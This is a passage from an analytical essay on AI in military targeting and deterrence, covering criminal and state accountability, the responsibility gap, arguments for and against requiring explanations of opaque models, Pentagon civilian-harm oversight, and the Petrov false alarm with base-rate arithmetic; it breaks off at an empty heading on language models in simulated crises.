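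Kwik and Van Engers (2021) reach a similar conclusion about weapons in *Algorithmic fog of war*. They argue that armies have strong incentives to use AI in complicated, changing surroundings, and that these incentives push them towards opaque models that perform better. But such models make a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee before an attack and harder to explain afterwards. They accept that no rule of the law of war bans opaque models as such, but argue that using a fully opaque one could still violate that law.

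The usual reply is to dispute the third premise. War is uncertain, and the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he mistakenly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed, from the facts as they appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later applied a stricter test to proportionality. It considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

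Commanders also rely on many things they can't fully explain. Few could derive a radar track from the raw signal, an informant's handler may refuse to say how the informant knows something, and nobody can say exactly what a sniffer dog has smelled. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law permits reliance on automated technology in making these judgements, but within limits, because people must be able to reasonably foresee and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. Corn (2026), a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, stresses in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that timely and accurate information is often critical to meeting legal obligations.

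The reply shows that Sullivan's third premise is too strong. People can have good reason to trust an output without knowing how the software produced it, if they know how often the software is right in similar cases. The colonel could reasonably give weight to a label from a network that had correctly identified 990 of 1,000 trucks in orchards, but he couldn't reasonably rely on the label alone if nobody had tested the network on farm vehicles. Few image networks have a record comparable to that of radar, which headquarters came to trust through decades of testing and whose operators know many of the conditions in which it fails.

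A good record helps less with proportionality. Testers can measure how often a network identifies launchers correctly because they can check whether a truck was a launcher, but they have no similar way to check whether five deaths were excessive for destroying one. If software recommended an attack as proportionate, no success rate could justify trusting the recommendation as it can a label, so the commander would have to see the estimates behind the recommendation and weigh them herself. Sullivan's argument is therefore most convincing for software that weighs civilian lives against military gains, and weakest for software that only identifies objects.

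### Criminal responsibility

Breaking these rules is not always a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crime of attacking civilians requires the attacker to direct the attack at them intentionally. If a target is wrongly labelled a launcher and an analyst honestly believes the label, she intends to attack a launcher, so she does not commit this crime. A disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC.

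In October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, explained that the label "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Some courts do not always require intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal, for example, held that recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would cover an officer who approved a model's targets without checking them, knowing that it often mistook farm trucks for launchers, but not an officer who knew nothing about the error rate. Criminal law can therefore give an army a perverse reason to keep its officers ignorant of a model's errors.

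A commander who has officers approve many targets chosen by software can be almost certain that at least one is a civilian without knowing which. It is uncertain whether a court would treat that knowledge as intent. Suppose one in ten of the people a system marks as fighters are civilians, the error rate that officers reportedly knew of in Lavender's case. An officer who approves one name then has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a commander orders 100 such approvals, with no further checks and independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 99.99%.

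The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fill the gap. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. He can still be guilty because of his own orders, and military law can punish neglect of duty without proof of intent.

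An honest mistake can also involve so many people that no individual seems guilty. In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had proposed the site as a target, mistaking it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to blame the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. No AI was involved, but an AI system would have added the people who developed it, trained it and set its thresholds to those whose responsibility had to be considered.

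### What states and suppliers owe

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, usually regardless of anyone's intent. Additional Protocol I and a 1907 treaty that the United States has ratified both provide for compensation when a state's forces violate the rules. But a strike based on a reasonable mistake may not violate the rules, in which case the state may owe the victims' families nothing. Rebecca Crootof's 2022 article *War Torts* proposes making states liable for certain civilian harms in war even when they broke no rule.

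It is often harder to find a court that will hear a case than to prove that the law was broken. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law barred claims against the government arising from combat and, by extension, such claims against the companies. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, about $249,000 for each, without admitting legal responsibility.

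The decision to dismiss the claim against the Aegis companies shows how well American law shields military suppliers. In an earlier case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The last condition could matter for AI. A company that knew its model failed in deserts and did not tell the government would have a weaker defence than one that had shared its test results.

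Suppliers are therefore held accountable mostly through contracts. Palantir's disclaimer about the data in Maven matters because an army can't enforce what its contract leaves out.

A supplier can also try to restrict what its customer does. According to Lyngaas, Anthropic insisted on limits to how the Pentagon could use its models, which led to a legal battle. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) trace the conflict to a contract dispute in February 2026 and see it as a fight over who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of such systems. Lyngaas notes that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI. Contract terms may therefore be among the few written limits on how the military uses a particular model. They are a weak substitute for public rules, because the parties can change them privately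 and victims usually can't enforce them.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it well enough to control it. When a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker and its operator may both be unable to do so.

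In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon attacked people who had surrendered. He argued that blaming the programmer would be unfair if she had warned of the risk or couldn't have foreseen the weapon's choice, and that blaming the commander would be unfair if the weapon really chose its own target. He also argued that punishing the machine would make no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

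The standard answer is that a commander who deploys a weapon takes responsibility for its risks. A general who orders an artillery barrage can't predict where every shell will land, but he knows roughly how they scatter and must decide whether the risk is acceptable. An army can likewise test how often an autonomous weapon fails and give its commanders the results. Sparrow thought this answer worked only as long as the weapon was more like artillery than like a soldier who makes his own decisions. No weapon in current use is clearly like such a soldier, so for now the answer is largely convincing.

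It is fair to hold the commander responsible only if he knew the weapon's failure rate, could have refused to use it, and had time to think. Armies don't always meet these conditions. When they don't, the commander resembles the operators whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), by contrast, warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* of a "moral buffer", in which the machine's part in a decision weakens people's sense of responsibility for it.

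The philosophical gap is also narrower than the legal one. Nobody went to prison for Kunduz or Belgrade, and neither case involved an autonomous machine. People escaped criminal punishment because they lacked intent or had relied on others. AI makes such cases more likely by adding people to the decision chain and speeding up approvals, even if a human formally decides on every target. Better test results and records would help courts establish what commanders knew, but negligence would still not be a war crime.

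### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes two obstacles to accountability. The first black box is official secrecy. The public and most courts can't examine national security decisions, so democracies rely instead on people with access to classified information, such as inspectors general, congressional committees, government lawyers and allies. The second is the AI model, because even an inspector with every security clearance may be unable to find out why it picked a target.

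Opacity also makes it harder for officials to justify their decisions to these overseers. A targeting officer can explain a secret source to a closed committee, but she can't explain a score she doesn't understand herself. The committee then learns only that the software recommended the target and that she agreed.

Making the model perfectly readable and every file public still wouldn't help if nobody had recorded the use of AI, as may have been the case with the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

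### Who has the means to investigate

Investigating a strike takes staff, data and access, and the US military has recently lost much of the staff and data. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to adopt a policy on civilian harm. According to Just Security, this followed nearly two decades of war in which American operations killed more than 20,000 civilians, by Airwars' 2021 estimate. The Pentagon followed in August 2022 with a plan containing 11 objectives and 133 actions.

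The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May (DoD OIG, 2026). By February 2025 the military had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, but by the end of September it had not fully achieved any of them. In February 2025, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary separately proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025.

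The military also stopped funding a data platform that had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. The inspector general was not reviewing AI systems, but the decision also matters for AI. The 2018 law requires a policy that covers identifying the causes of civilian casualties. Without shared data on past strikes, investigators would struggle to tell whether strikes on targets recommended by Maven go wrong more often than other strikes, or whether most mistakes happen in one kind of terrain.

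The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not comply with the policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the Pentagon needed one. At the time of the report, all the recommendations remained unresolved.

The Intercept (2026) quotes a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre who called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The article also reports that the commander of the war on Iran had just told Congress that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned platform could have helped corroborate such reports.

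The report led to a confrontation in the House Armed Services Committee. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes how Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that the Pentagon was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request a year earlier that Congress repeal the law requiring the civilian protection centre.

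*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. If that assistant helps to assess a strike that Maven helped to plan, investigators will need records of both systems. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the reaction to civilian deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that did not include its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

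Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about Minab on 12 March. They asked whether AI had helped to select targets, assess intelligence or make legal determinations, at what point a human reviewed its output, and whether anyone had verified the school as a target. These questions closely follow the legal duties. The question about legal determinations is especially important because the answer would show whether software had gone beyond identifying objects and started weighing civilian harm.

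The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held the September hearing at which witnesses questioned the value of human approval. According to the notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), experts disagree about whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university. Nobody from the Pentagon or a software supplier was listed, so the hearing could air criticisms but not establish what had happened in a particular strike.

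*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds that members of Congress are taking steps to regulate military AI but that their proposals leave important gaps. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. These questions would carry the most weight if they came from the armed services committees, which can subpoena witnesses and write the annual defence bill, whereas the Lantos commission has no legislative jurisdiction.

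## Why lethal stakes might require more explanation, and the objections

No rule in the law of war explicitly requires an army to explain how a model reached its output. The argument for requiring an explanation anyway is moral and has four premises.

1. Those who kill owe a justification.
2. The justification must rest on the reasons that actually led to the act.
3. An opaque output supplies a success rate, not such reasons.
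4. The duty to justify grows with the gravity and irreversibility of the harm.

If all four premises are true, an army that lets an opaque model choose its targets violates a serious duty, while a shop that uses a similar model to recommend shoes does nothing wrong. Each premise is plausible but faces a serious objection.

### Whether enemies are owed reasons

Civilian law gives some idea of why justifications matter. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), one purpose of giving reasons in law is to make decisions better and more just. Giving reasons prompts officials to review their own decisions and gives other people grounds for an appeal.

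In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the demand for explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to have a say in the rules that govern them, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and hold officials to account for mistakes. One of her examples is a computer model that Washington, D.C. used to evaluate schoolteachers. The city considered its scores when deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

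People in a war zone have the same interest. If software scores them partly on how often they change address, as Lavender reportedly does, a man who keeps moving to escape the bombing may start to look like a fighter. He can't avoid this if he doesn't know what the software counts.

But Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. An enemy soldier has no such relationship with the army attacking him. That army may legally kill him without warning, he can't appeal, and telling him how it picks its targets would help him hide. Her argument therefore gives enemy fighters no claim to an explanation. It fits people under military occupation much better, because the occupier governs them.

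The attacking country's own citizens may also have a claim to an explanation. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. An army kills in the name of its country's citizens, so they have reason to ask how it chooses its targets, even if only a committee with security clearance can hear the full answer.

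The duty to justify killing therefore still applies, but more narrowly. An army needs a reason that it can give to someone for believing that the person it targets is a soldier, because if it is wrong, it has killed a civilian. It doesn't owe a soldier a reason for treating him as one.

### Human intuition and the double standard

Suppose the colonel had ordered the strike on the truck in the orchard because of a grudge against its owner, and investigators had then found rockets under the pipes. The truck would have been a lawful target, but the colonel could hardly take credit for that, since he would have struck it anyway. A justification therefore has to rest on the reasons that actually led to the act. Otherwise an army could attack first and justify the attack with whatever it found afterward.

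Human judgement often fails this test. An experienced analyst may feel that a truck looks wrong without being able to say why, and people sincerely give reasons that did not cause their choices. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of such problems in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly conclude that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

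Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks this objection into two claims: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. The second claim is easier to doubt, because a headquarters that receives unexplained judgements from both people and AI may have reason to demand more transparency from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

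Targeting seems to justify a higher standard. An analyst with bad judgement affects only the targets she reviews, whereas a fault in a model affects every headquarters that uses it. A colleague can also ask the analyst what would change her mind, and a court can punish her for lying about it. The model is easier to examine in one respect, though, because engineers can test it on ten thousand altered pictures of a truck, which would be impractical with an analyst.

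Vredenburgh herself doubts that people usually need the actual reasons behind a particular decision. She describes an Australian programme that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once they knew the general method, they could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases. She therefore defends a right to know the relevant rules and the reasons for them. In targeting, this would require an army to be able to tell at least its own lawyers which features it treats as signs of a launcher and why, but not to reconstruct every calculation.

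That demand is easier to meet, but it helps only if someone can use the rules to object. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused her for her short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision but may still have no way to challenge it. The driver of the truck doesn't know that anyone is making a decision about him, so he depends on someone at headquarters to challenge the label before the strike.

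### Whether a success rate can be a reason

Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Any one of them is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people think a court should convict a man on that figure alone, because it would be the same for the prisoner who didn't attack. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s. Opaque models raise a similar worry. If a model is right about 91% of the trucks that score 0.91, the colonel knows how reliable it is for trucks with that score, but seems to know nothing about this truck in particular.

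The comparison somewhat understates the evidence the model provides. The 99% doesn't depend on anything the individual prisoner did, but the truck's score depends on a picture of that truck, and an empty truck would probably have scored lower. A well-tested label is therefore evidence about the individual truck, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about a patient even if the nurse doesn't know how thermometers work.

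Medicine also supports relying on tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

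The bioethicist Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. He treats the fact that lives are at stake as a reason to use the tested method.

Opinion in medicine is divided, though. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions.

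Success rates are also harder to trust in war than in medicine. A doctor usually finds out whether the patient recovered, but an army may never learn who was in a truck it struck. An enemy who hears about new targeting software will also try to fool it, a problem that doesn't arise when software looks for tumours.

A good success rate can also measure the wrong thing, and an explanation may reveal this. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The rating was accurate for past patients, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthmatics home could have killed them. Software trained on past strikes might likewise rate the streets around hospitals as safe to bomb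 because earlier crews had taken special care there.

A success rate can be a reason to act, but someone has to know enough about the system to judge whether its tests resembled the current case.

### Accuracy and delay

Many institutions demand more justification when more is at stake. Courts require stronger proof to imprison someone than to make him pay a debt. Vredenburgh applies a similar principle. She accepts fairly abstract explanations when an institution hands out benefits, but rules out opaque procedures that seriously harm people who have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

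Irreversibility is harder to use as an argument for explanation. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) warns that even in civilian life, a remedy based on an explanation will often come too late for the person affected. For someone killed in a strike, it always comes too late. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to demand an explanation before a strike, but it is equally a reason for any other measure that prevents mistakes.

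A more accurate model is one way to prevent mistakes. A civilian standing near the truck would presumably prefer an opaque model that avoids killing him to a readable one that doesn't. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. If she is right, higher stakes strengthen the duty to test these systems, but create a duty to explain their decisions only where explanations improve the results.

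Explanations also take time, and people can die because of the delay. Suppose an army's software flags 100 trucks, of which 90 are launchers, and a ten-minute check would clear five of the other ten, saving five drivers. If 5% of the launchers fire during those ten minutes and each salvo kills two people, the delay leads to nine deaths (90 × 0.05 × 2). The check saves lives overall only if fewer than about 2.8% of the launchers fire in that time.

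This calculation gives all deaths equal weight, which many people would reject. Killing a driver by mistake is arguably worse than failing to stop the enemy from killing someone, and the people the rockets would hit may be soldiers. The argument from delay is also much weaker for targets that can't move. The site in Minab had been in the database for years, which left plenty of time to check it before the war.

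### Wood's dissent

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood doubts that explanations help much on the battlefield. He doesn't want armies to abandon explainable AI, but he thinks it is valuable mainly to the engineers who design systems and find out why they went wrong, and much less to the soldiers who use them.

Wood starts by narrowing the problem. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of radars and jammers, and a ship's close-in defences react mainly to an object's speed and heading. A soldier who can predict when such a weapon will work doesn't need to know why. Other systems are opaque, but Wood thinks they have little opportunity to make terrible mistakes. His example is the dogfighting software that outperformed human pilots in a DARPA competition.

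Nobody can read explanations while an unsupervised weapon is operating, and Wood argues that explaining its possible decisions beforehand wouldn't help either. Those explanations would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so they would be either too long to use or incomplete.

When a person can intervene, Wood sees other dangers. Explanations can mislead, as in an example he borrows from Cynthia Rudin, where the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a picture of a dog. Fuller explanations take longer to read and may require soldiers to be trained computer scientists as well. An army might also assume that anyone with general training can use an explainable system, or treat explainability as a "check box" for permissible use.

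Wood would rather have armies build close teams of people and machines. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog, whose mind nobody can read but whose handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. He illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy, who sniffs faster and more frantically when he knows food is nearby. A stranger who has never seen Buddy's normal sniffing wouldn't know what the frantic sniffing means.

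Much of this is convincing, and it fits the evidence that heat maps give little help to a hurried analyst. Wood also blames the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on poor teamwork between people and machines rather than on opaque software, which is consistent with the official finding that the ship's sensor data were accurate.

The comparison with dogs is less convincing for decision-support software. A handler works with one animal for a long time and usually sees its mistakes, but an analyst may never learn which of her approvals were wrong, and an update can suddenly change a model's behavior. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and design their systems to risk missing real targets rather than hitting wrong ones. That assumption doesn't hold for an army that lowers its threshold to get more targets.

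His objections are also mostly about explanations of the model. They hardly apply to a note that a location record is ten years old, which takes seconds to read and requires no knowledge of computer science.

### Two systems and 1,000 nominations

The dispute is partly about facts and partly about values, and an invented example helps separate them. Suppose an opaque system nominates 1,000 targets and is wrong about 40 of them, and reviewers catch 10% of the errors, leaving 36. If a readable system is wrong about 80 of 1,000, its reviewers would have to catch 44 of those errors, or 55%, to match the opaque system.

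The share they have to catch depends heavily on how much less accurate the readable system is.

| Errors by the readable system | Share its reviewers must catch to leave 36 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 10% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 80 | 55% |
| 120 | 70% |

Research on explanations gives little reason to expect that adding an explanation alone would raise the share from 10% to 55%. Reviewers might do better with a rule they can check against the evidence, but an army would have to test that. For some jobs, the readable system may be just as accurate as the other system, and then its reviewers would only have to do as well as the other system's reviewers.

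Stricter reviewers may also reject more real targets. The readable system nominates 920 real targets, so if its reviewers reject one in ten, 92 escape, and some may go on to kill people. Some errors may be more serious than others, and that difference matters more than the total number of errors. For example, a reviewer who learns that a nomination rests on an old record may catch a school nominated by mistake but miss a farm truck.

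An army could answer all these questions by testing both systems on the same cases with reviewers who work at wartime speed. If both systems left 36 equally serious errors and lost the same number of real targets, a moral disagreement would remain that further testing could not settle. People who value explanations only because they prevent mistakes would have no preference, while people who accept the four premises would still choose the readable system, because its users acted on reasons they can state.

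Now suppose the readable system leaves 40 errors. Choosing it means accepting four more mistaken strikes in exchange for knowing the reasons behind all of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to the additional victims. A better defence is that engineers can fix errors more easily when they understand them, so the readable system may make fewer next year. But this defence again depends on a factual claim. The moral argument therefore seems to justify choosing the readable system when the two perform about equally well, but not when it would kill more civilians in the long run.

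### The view that no explanation is enough

Some people reject this comparison because they think no explanation could make it acceptable to let a machine decide whether to kill someone. They argue that a machine doesn't understand that it is ending a life. Even with a perfectly faithful account of its calculations, a family would learn how the machine classified their son, but the account wouldn't show that anyone had considered whether he should die.

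In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) makes a more practical case supporting the Future of Life Institute's campaign for binding rules on autonomous weapons. She argues that algorithms detect patterns but not context, so they can't recognise an act of surrender. She also argues that better software would not remove the danger, because a weapon that can reliably tell people apart could help a regime hunt down particular individuals or groups. The ICRC and many campaign groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. According to Hehir, 130 governments support a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, though that need not mean a complete ban.

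Wood replies in a footnote that many missile-defence systems can already shoot down high-speed aircraft without human oversight, and critics of autonomous weapons rarely object to them. He concludes that delegating life-and-death decisions can't be the essential objection. A ban on weapons that target people partly avoids this reply, because it could still allow systems designed to stop incoming missiles and aircraft.

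Such a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons ever became better than soldiers at sparing civilians. People who object on principle would have to accept those deaths. Their objection also applies to decision-support systems like Maven if the person who formally decides approves whatever the software recommends.

Hehir also raises the problem of cumulative civilian harm. The legal test for civilian harm applies to one attack at a time. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes in a day and each lawfully killed ten civilians, 10,000 would die, and a good explanation for every strike would not justify the total.

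### What a higher bar could consist of

NATO's 2021 strategy promises that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable", which leaves open whether the appropriate level could be zero for some of them. One good reason to allow this is that requiring explanations everywhere could exclude deep networks from jobs in which they are the most accurate option. Another is that it would produce files that an enemy could steal and use to fool the software. These are weaker reasons not to require traceability, because a log of the model version, the score and the approval contains much less information about how the model works.

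Wood and colleagues recommend that armies judge particular systems rather than "AI" in general. Armies that do this can set different requirements for different uses, and for the periods before, during and after a strike.

| | Building on a target list | Launcher that may fire soon | Ship's defence against missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the army uses the system | Tests on similar buildings, and a readable model unless a black box clearly does better | Tests in similar terrain, including against decoys | Tests of when it fires wrongly, and limits on where the crew may switch it on |
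| During the decision | Source and age of the evidence, an independent check, an officer's written reason | Main evidence and error rate on similar scenes, plus a second source if there is time | No explanation, but a way to switch it off |
| After a strike | Full reconstruction, including a rerun of the model | Full reconstruction, including a rerun of the model | Logs that let engineers find the fault |

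After a strike there is time for a full explanation, and the army may owe one to the victims' families, who would need help using it. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts who can represent them and explain an institution's decisions, as caseworkers do in some welfare systems. A military version could be an advocate with security clearance who reads the file for a family and can demand the evidence behind it. The advocate couldn't tell the family everything, but could have checked for Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's relatives whether software had flagged the car beside him, if anyone had recorded that.

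## Deterrence and cyber operations

Any deaths from a false missile warning, or from malicious code that shuts down a computer, would result from how a government responds. Whoever approves the warning or the code therefore has to predict other people's reactions as well as the effects of a weapon.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the possible attacker that the defender can and would retaliate. The attacker also has to believe that the defender will leave him alone if he doesn't attack, because otherwise he gains nothing by holding back.

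### Where AI supports deterrence

Software can scan satellite and radar signals for missile launches, look for signs that an adversary is moving launchers or calling up reservists, and draft options for a response. Governments tried this long before modern machine learning. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a programme called RYaN to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the KGB also had a computer model that compared the two countries' strength using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data.

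Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. If a model uses reports like these, even a perfect explanation of its output can only show which reports mattered most, not whether the officers who wrote them believed them.

A commander needs an explanation to decide whether to believe a warning. An ally needs one to decide whether to send forces or open its bases, since the adversary may retaliate against the ally too. The adversary must be able to tell a deliberate threat from an exercise or a malfunction.

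Allies and adversaries can't inspect the commander's software, and they have more reason to suspect a lie. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Other governments' experts could examine the photographs, which they couldn't have done with a bare score from a model. But persuasive evidence can still be wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, used satellite images and intercepted calls to argue before the same council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. American inspectors later found no stockpiles.

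### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system rated the reliability of the warning as the highest possible. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he reported a false alarm.

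Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. The alert had passed through about 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast, and ground radar had found nothing to support it.

The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after launch. The small number of missiles was better evidence, though an attack could conceivably begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. The cause of the alarm turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

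None of his reasons required him to know how the software recognised a launch. A heat map would have shown bright spots over an American missile base, as it would for a real launch. A note that the sun was at an unusual angle to the satellite might have helped, but only if the designers had realised that this could cause a false alarm.

Petrov's report was one step in a longer process, and his superiors could have waited for the radar, although people often tell the story as if he alone prevented a war. If he had confirmed the attack, though, they would have had less time and less reason to doubt it. They later reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He said he had been holding a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and his explanation is a good argument for automatic logging.

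### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 alert period in 100,000 contains a real attack, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. Over ten million periods, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

The table shows how different improvements or extra evidence would change this.

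| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system raises an alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| The same, but the system never misses an attack | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| The same, but with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A second system also raises an alarm, but it repeats one in ten of the first system's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
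| A second, independent system stays silent | 1 | 9,990 | 0.01% |

Adding a second system is therefore far more useful than making the first more sensitive, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. Two models trained on the same satellite pictures might both mistake sunlight for a launch, but a radar wouldn't, because it doesn't detect light.

The confidence the system displays can greatly overstate the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose engineers trained it on equal numbers of launches and quiet periods. In that mixture 99.9% of alarms would be real, so the screen might display "99.9%" for an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real in practice. The engineers could correct for this if they knew how often nuclear attacks happen, but nobody has that data.

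That rate also changes with politics. If, during a severe crisis, 1 period in 1,000 contained an attack, the same alarm would be real about half the time. September 1983 was tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on the 1st, killing 269 people. An officer who believed war was close could reasonably have taken the alarm more seriously than Petrov did.

Independent evidence takes time to arrive, but a missile launched from the United States takes only about half an hour to reach Russia. A country can wait for that evidence if some of its nuclear forces, such as submarines at sea, would survive a first strike. A country that fears losing all its missiles on the ground has much less time to check.

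### Language models in simulated crises

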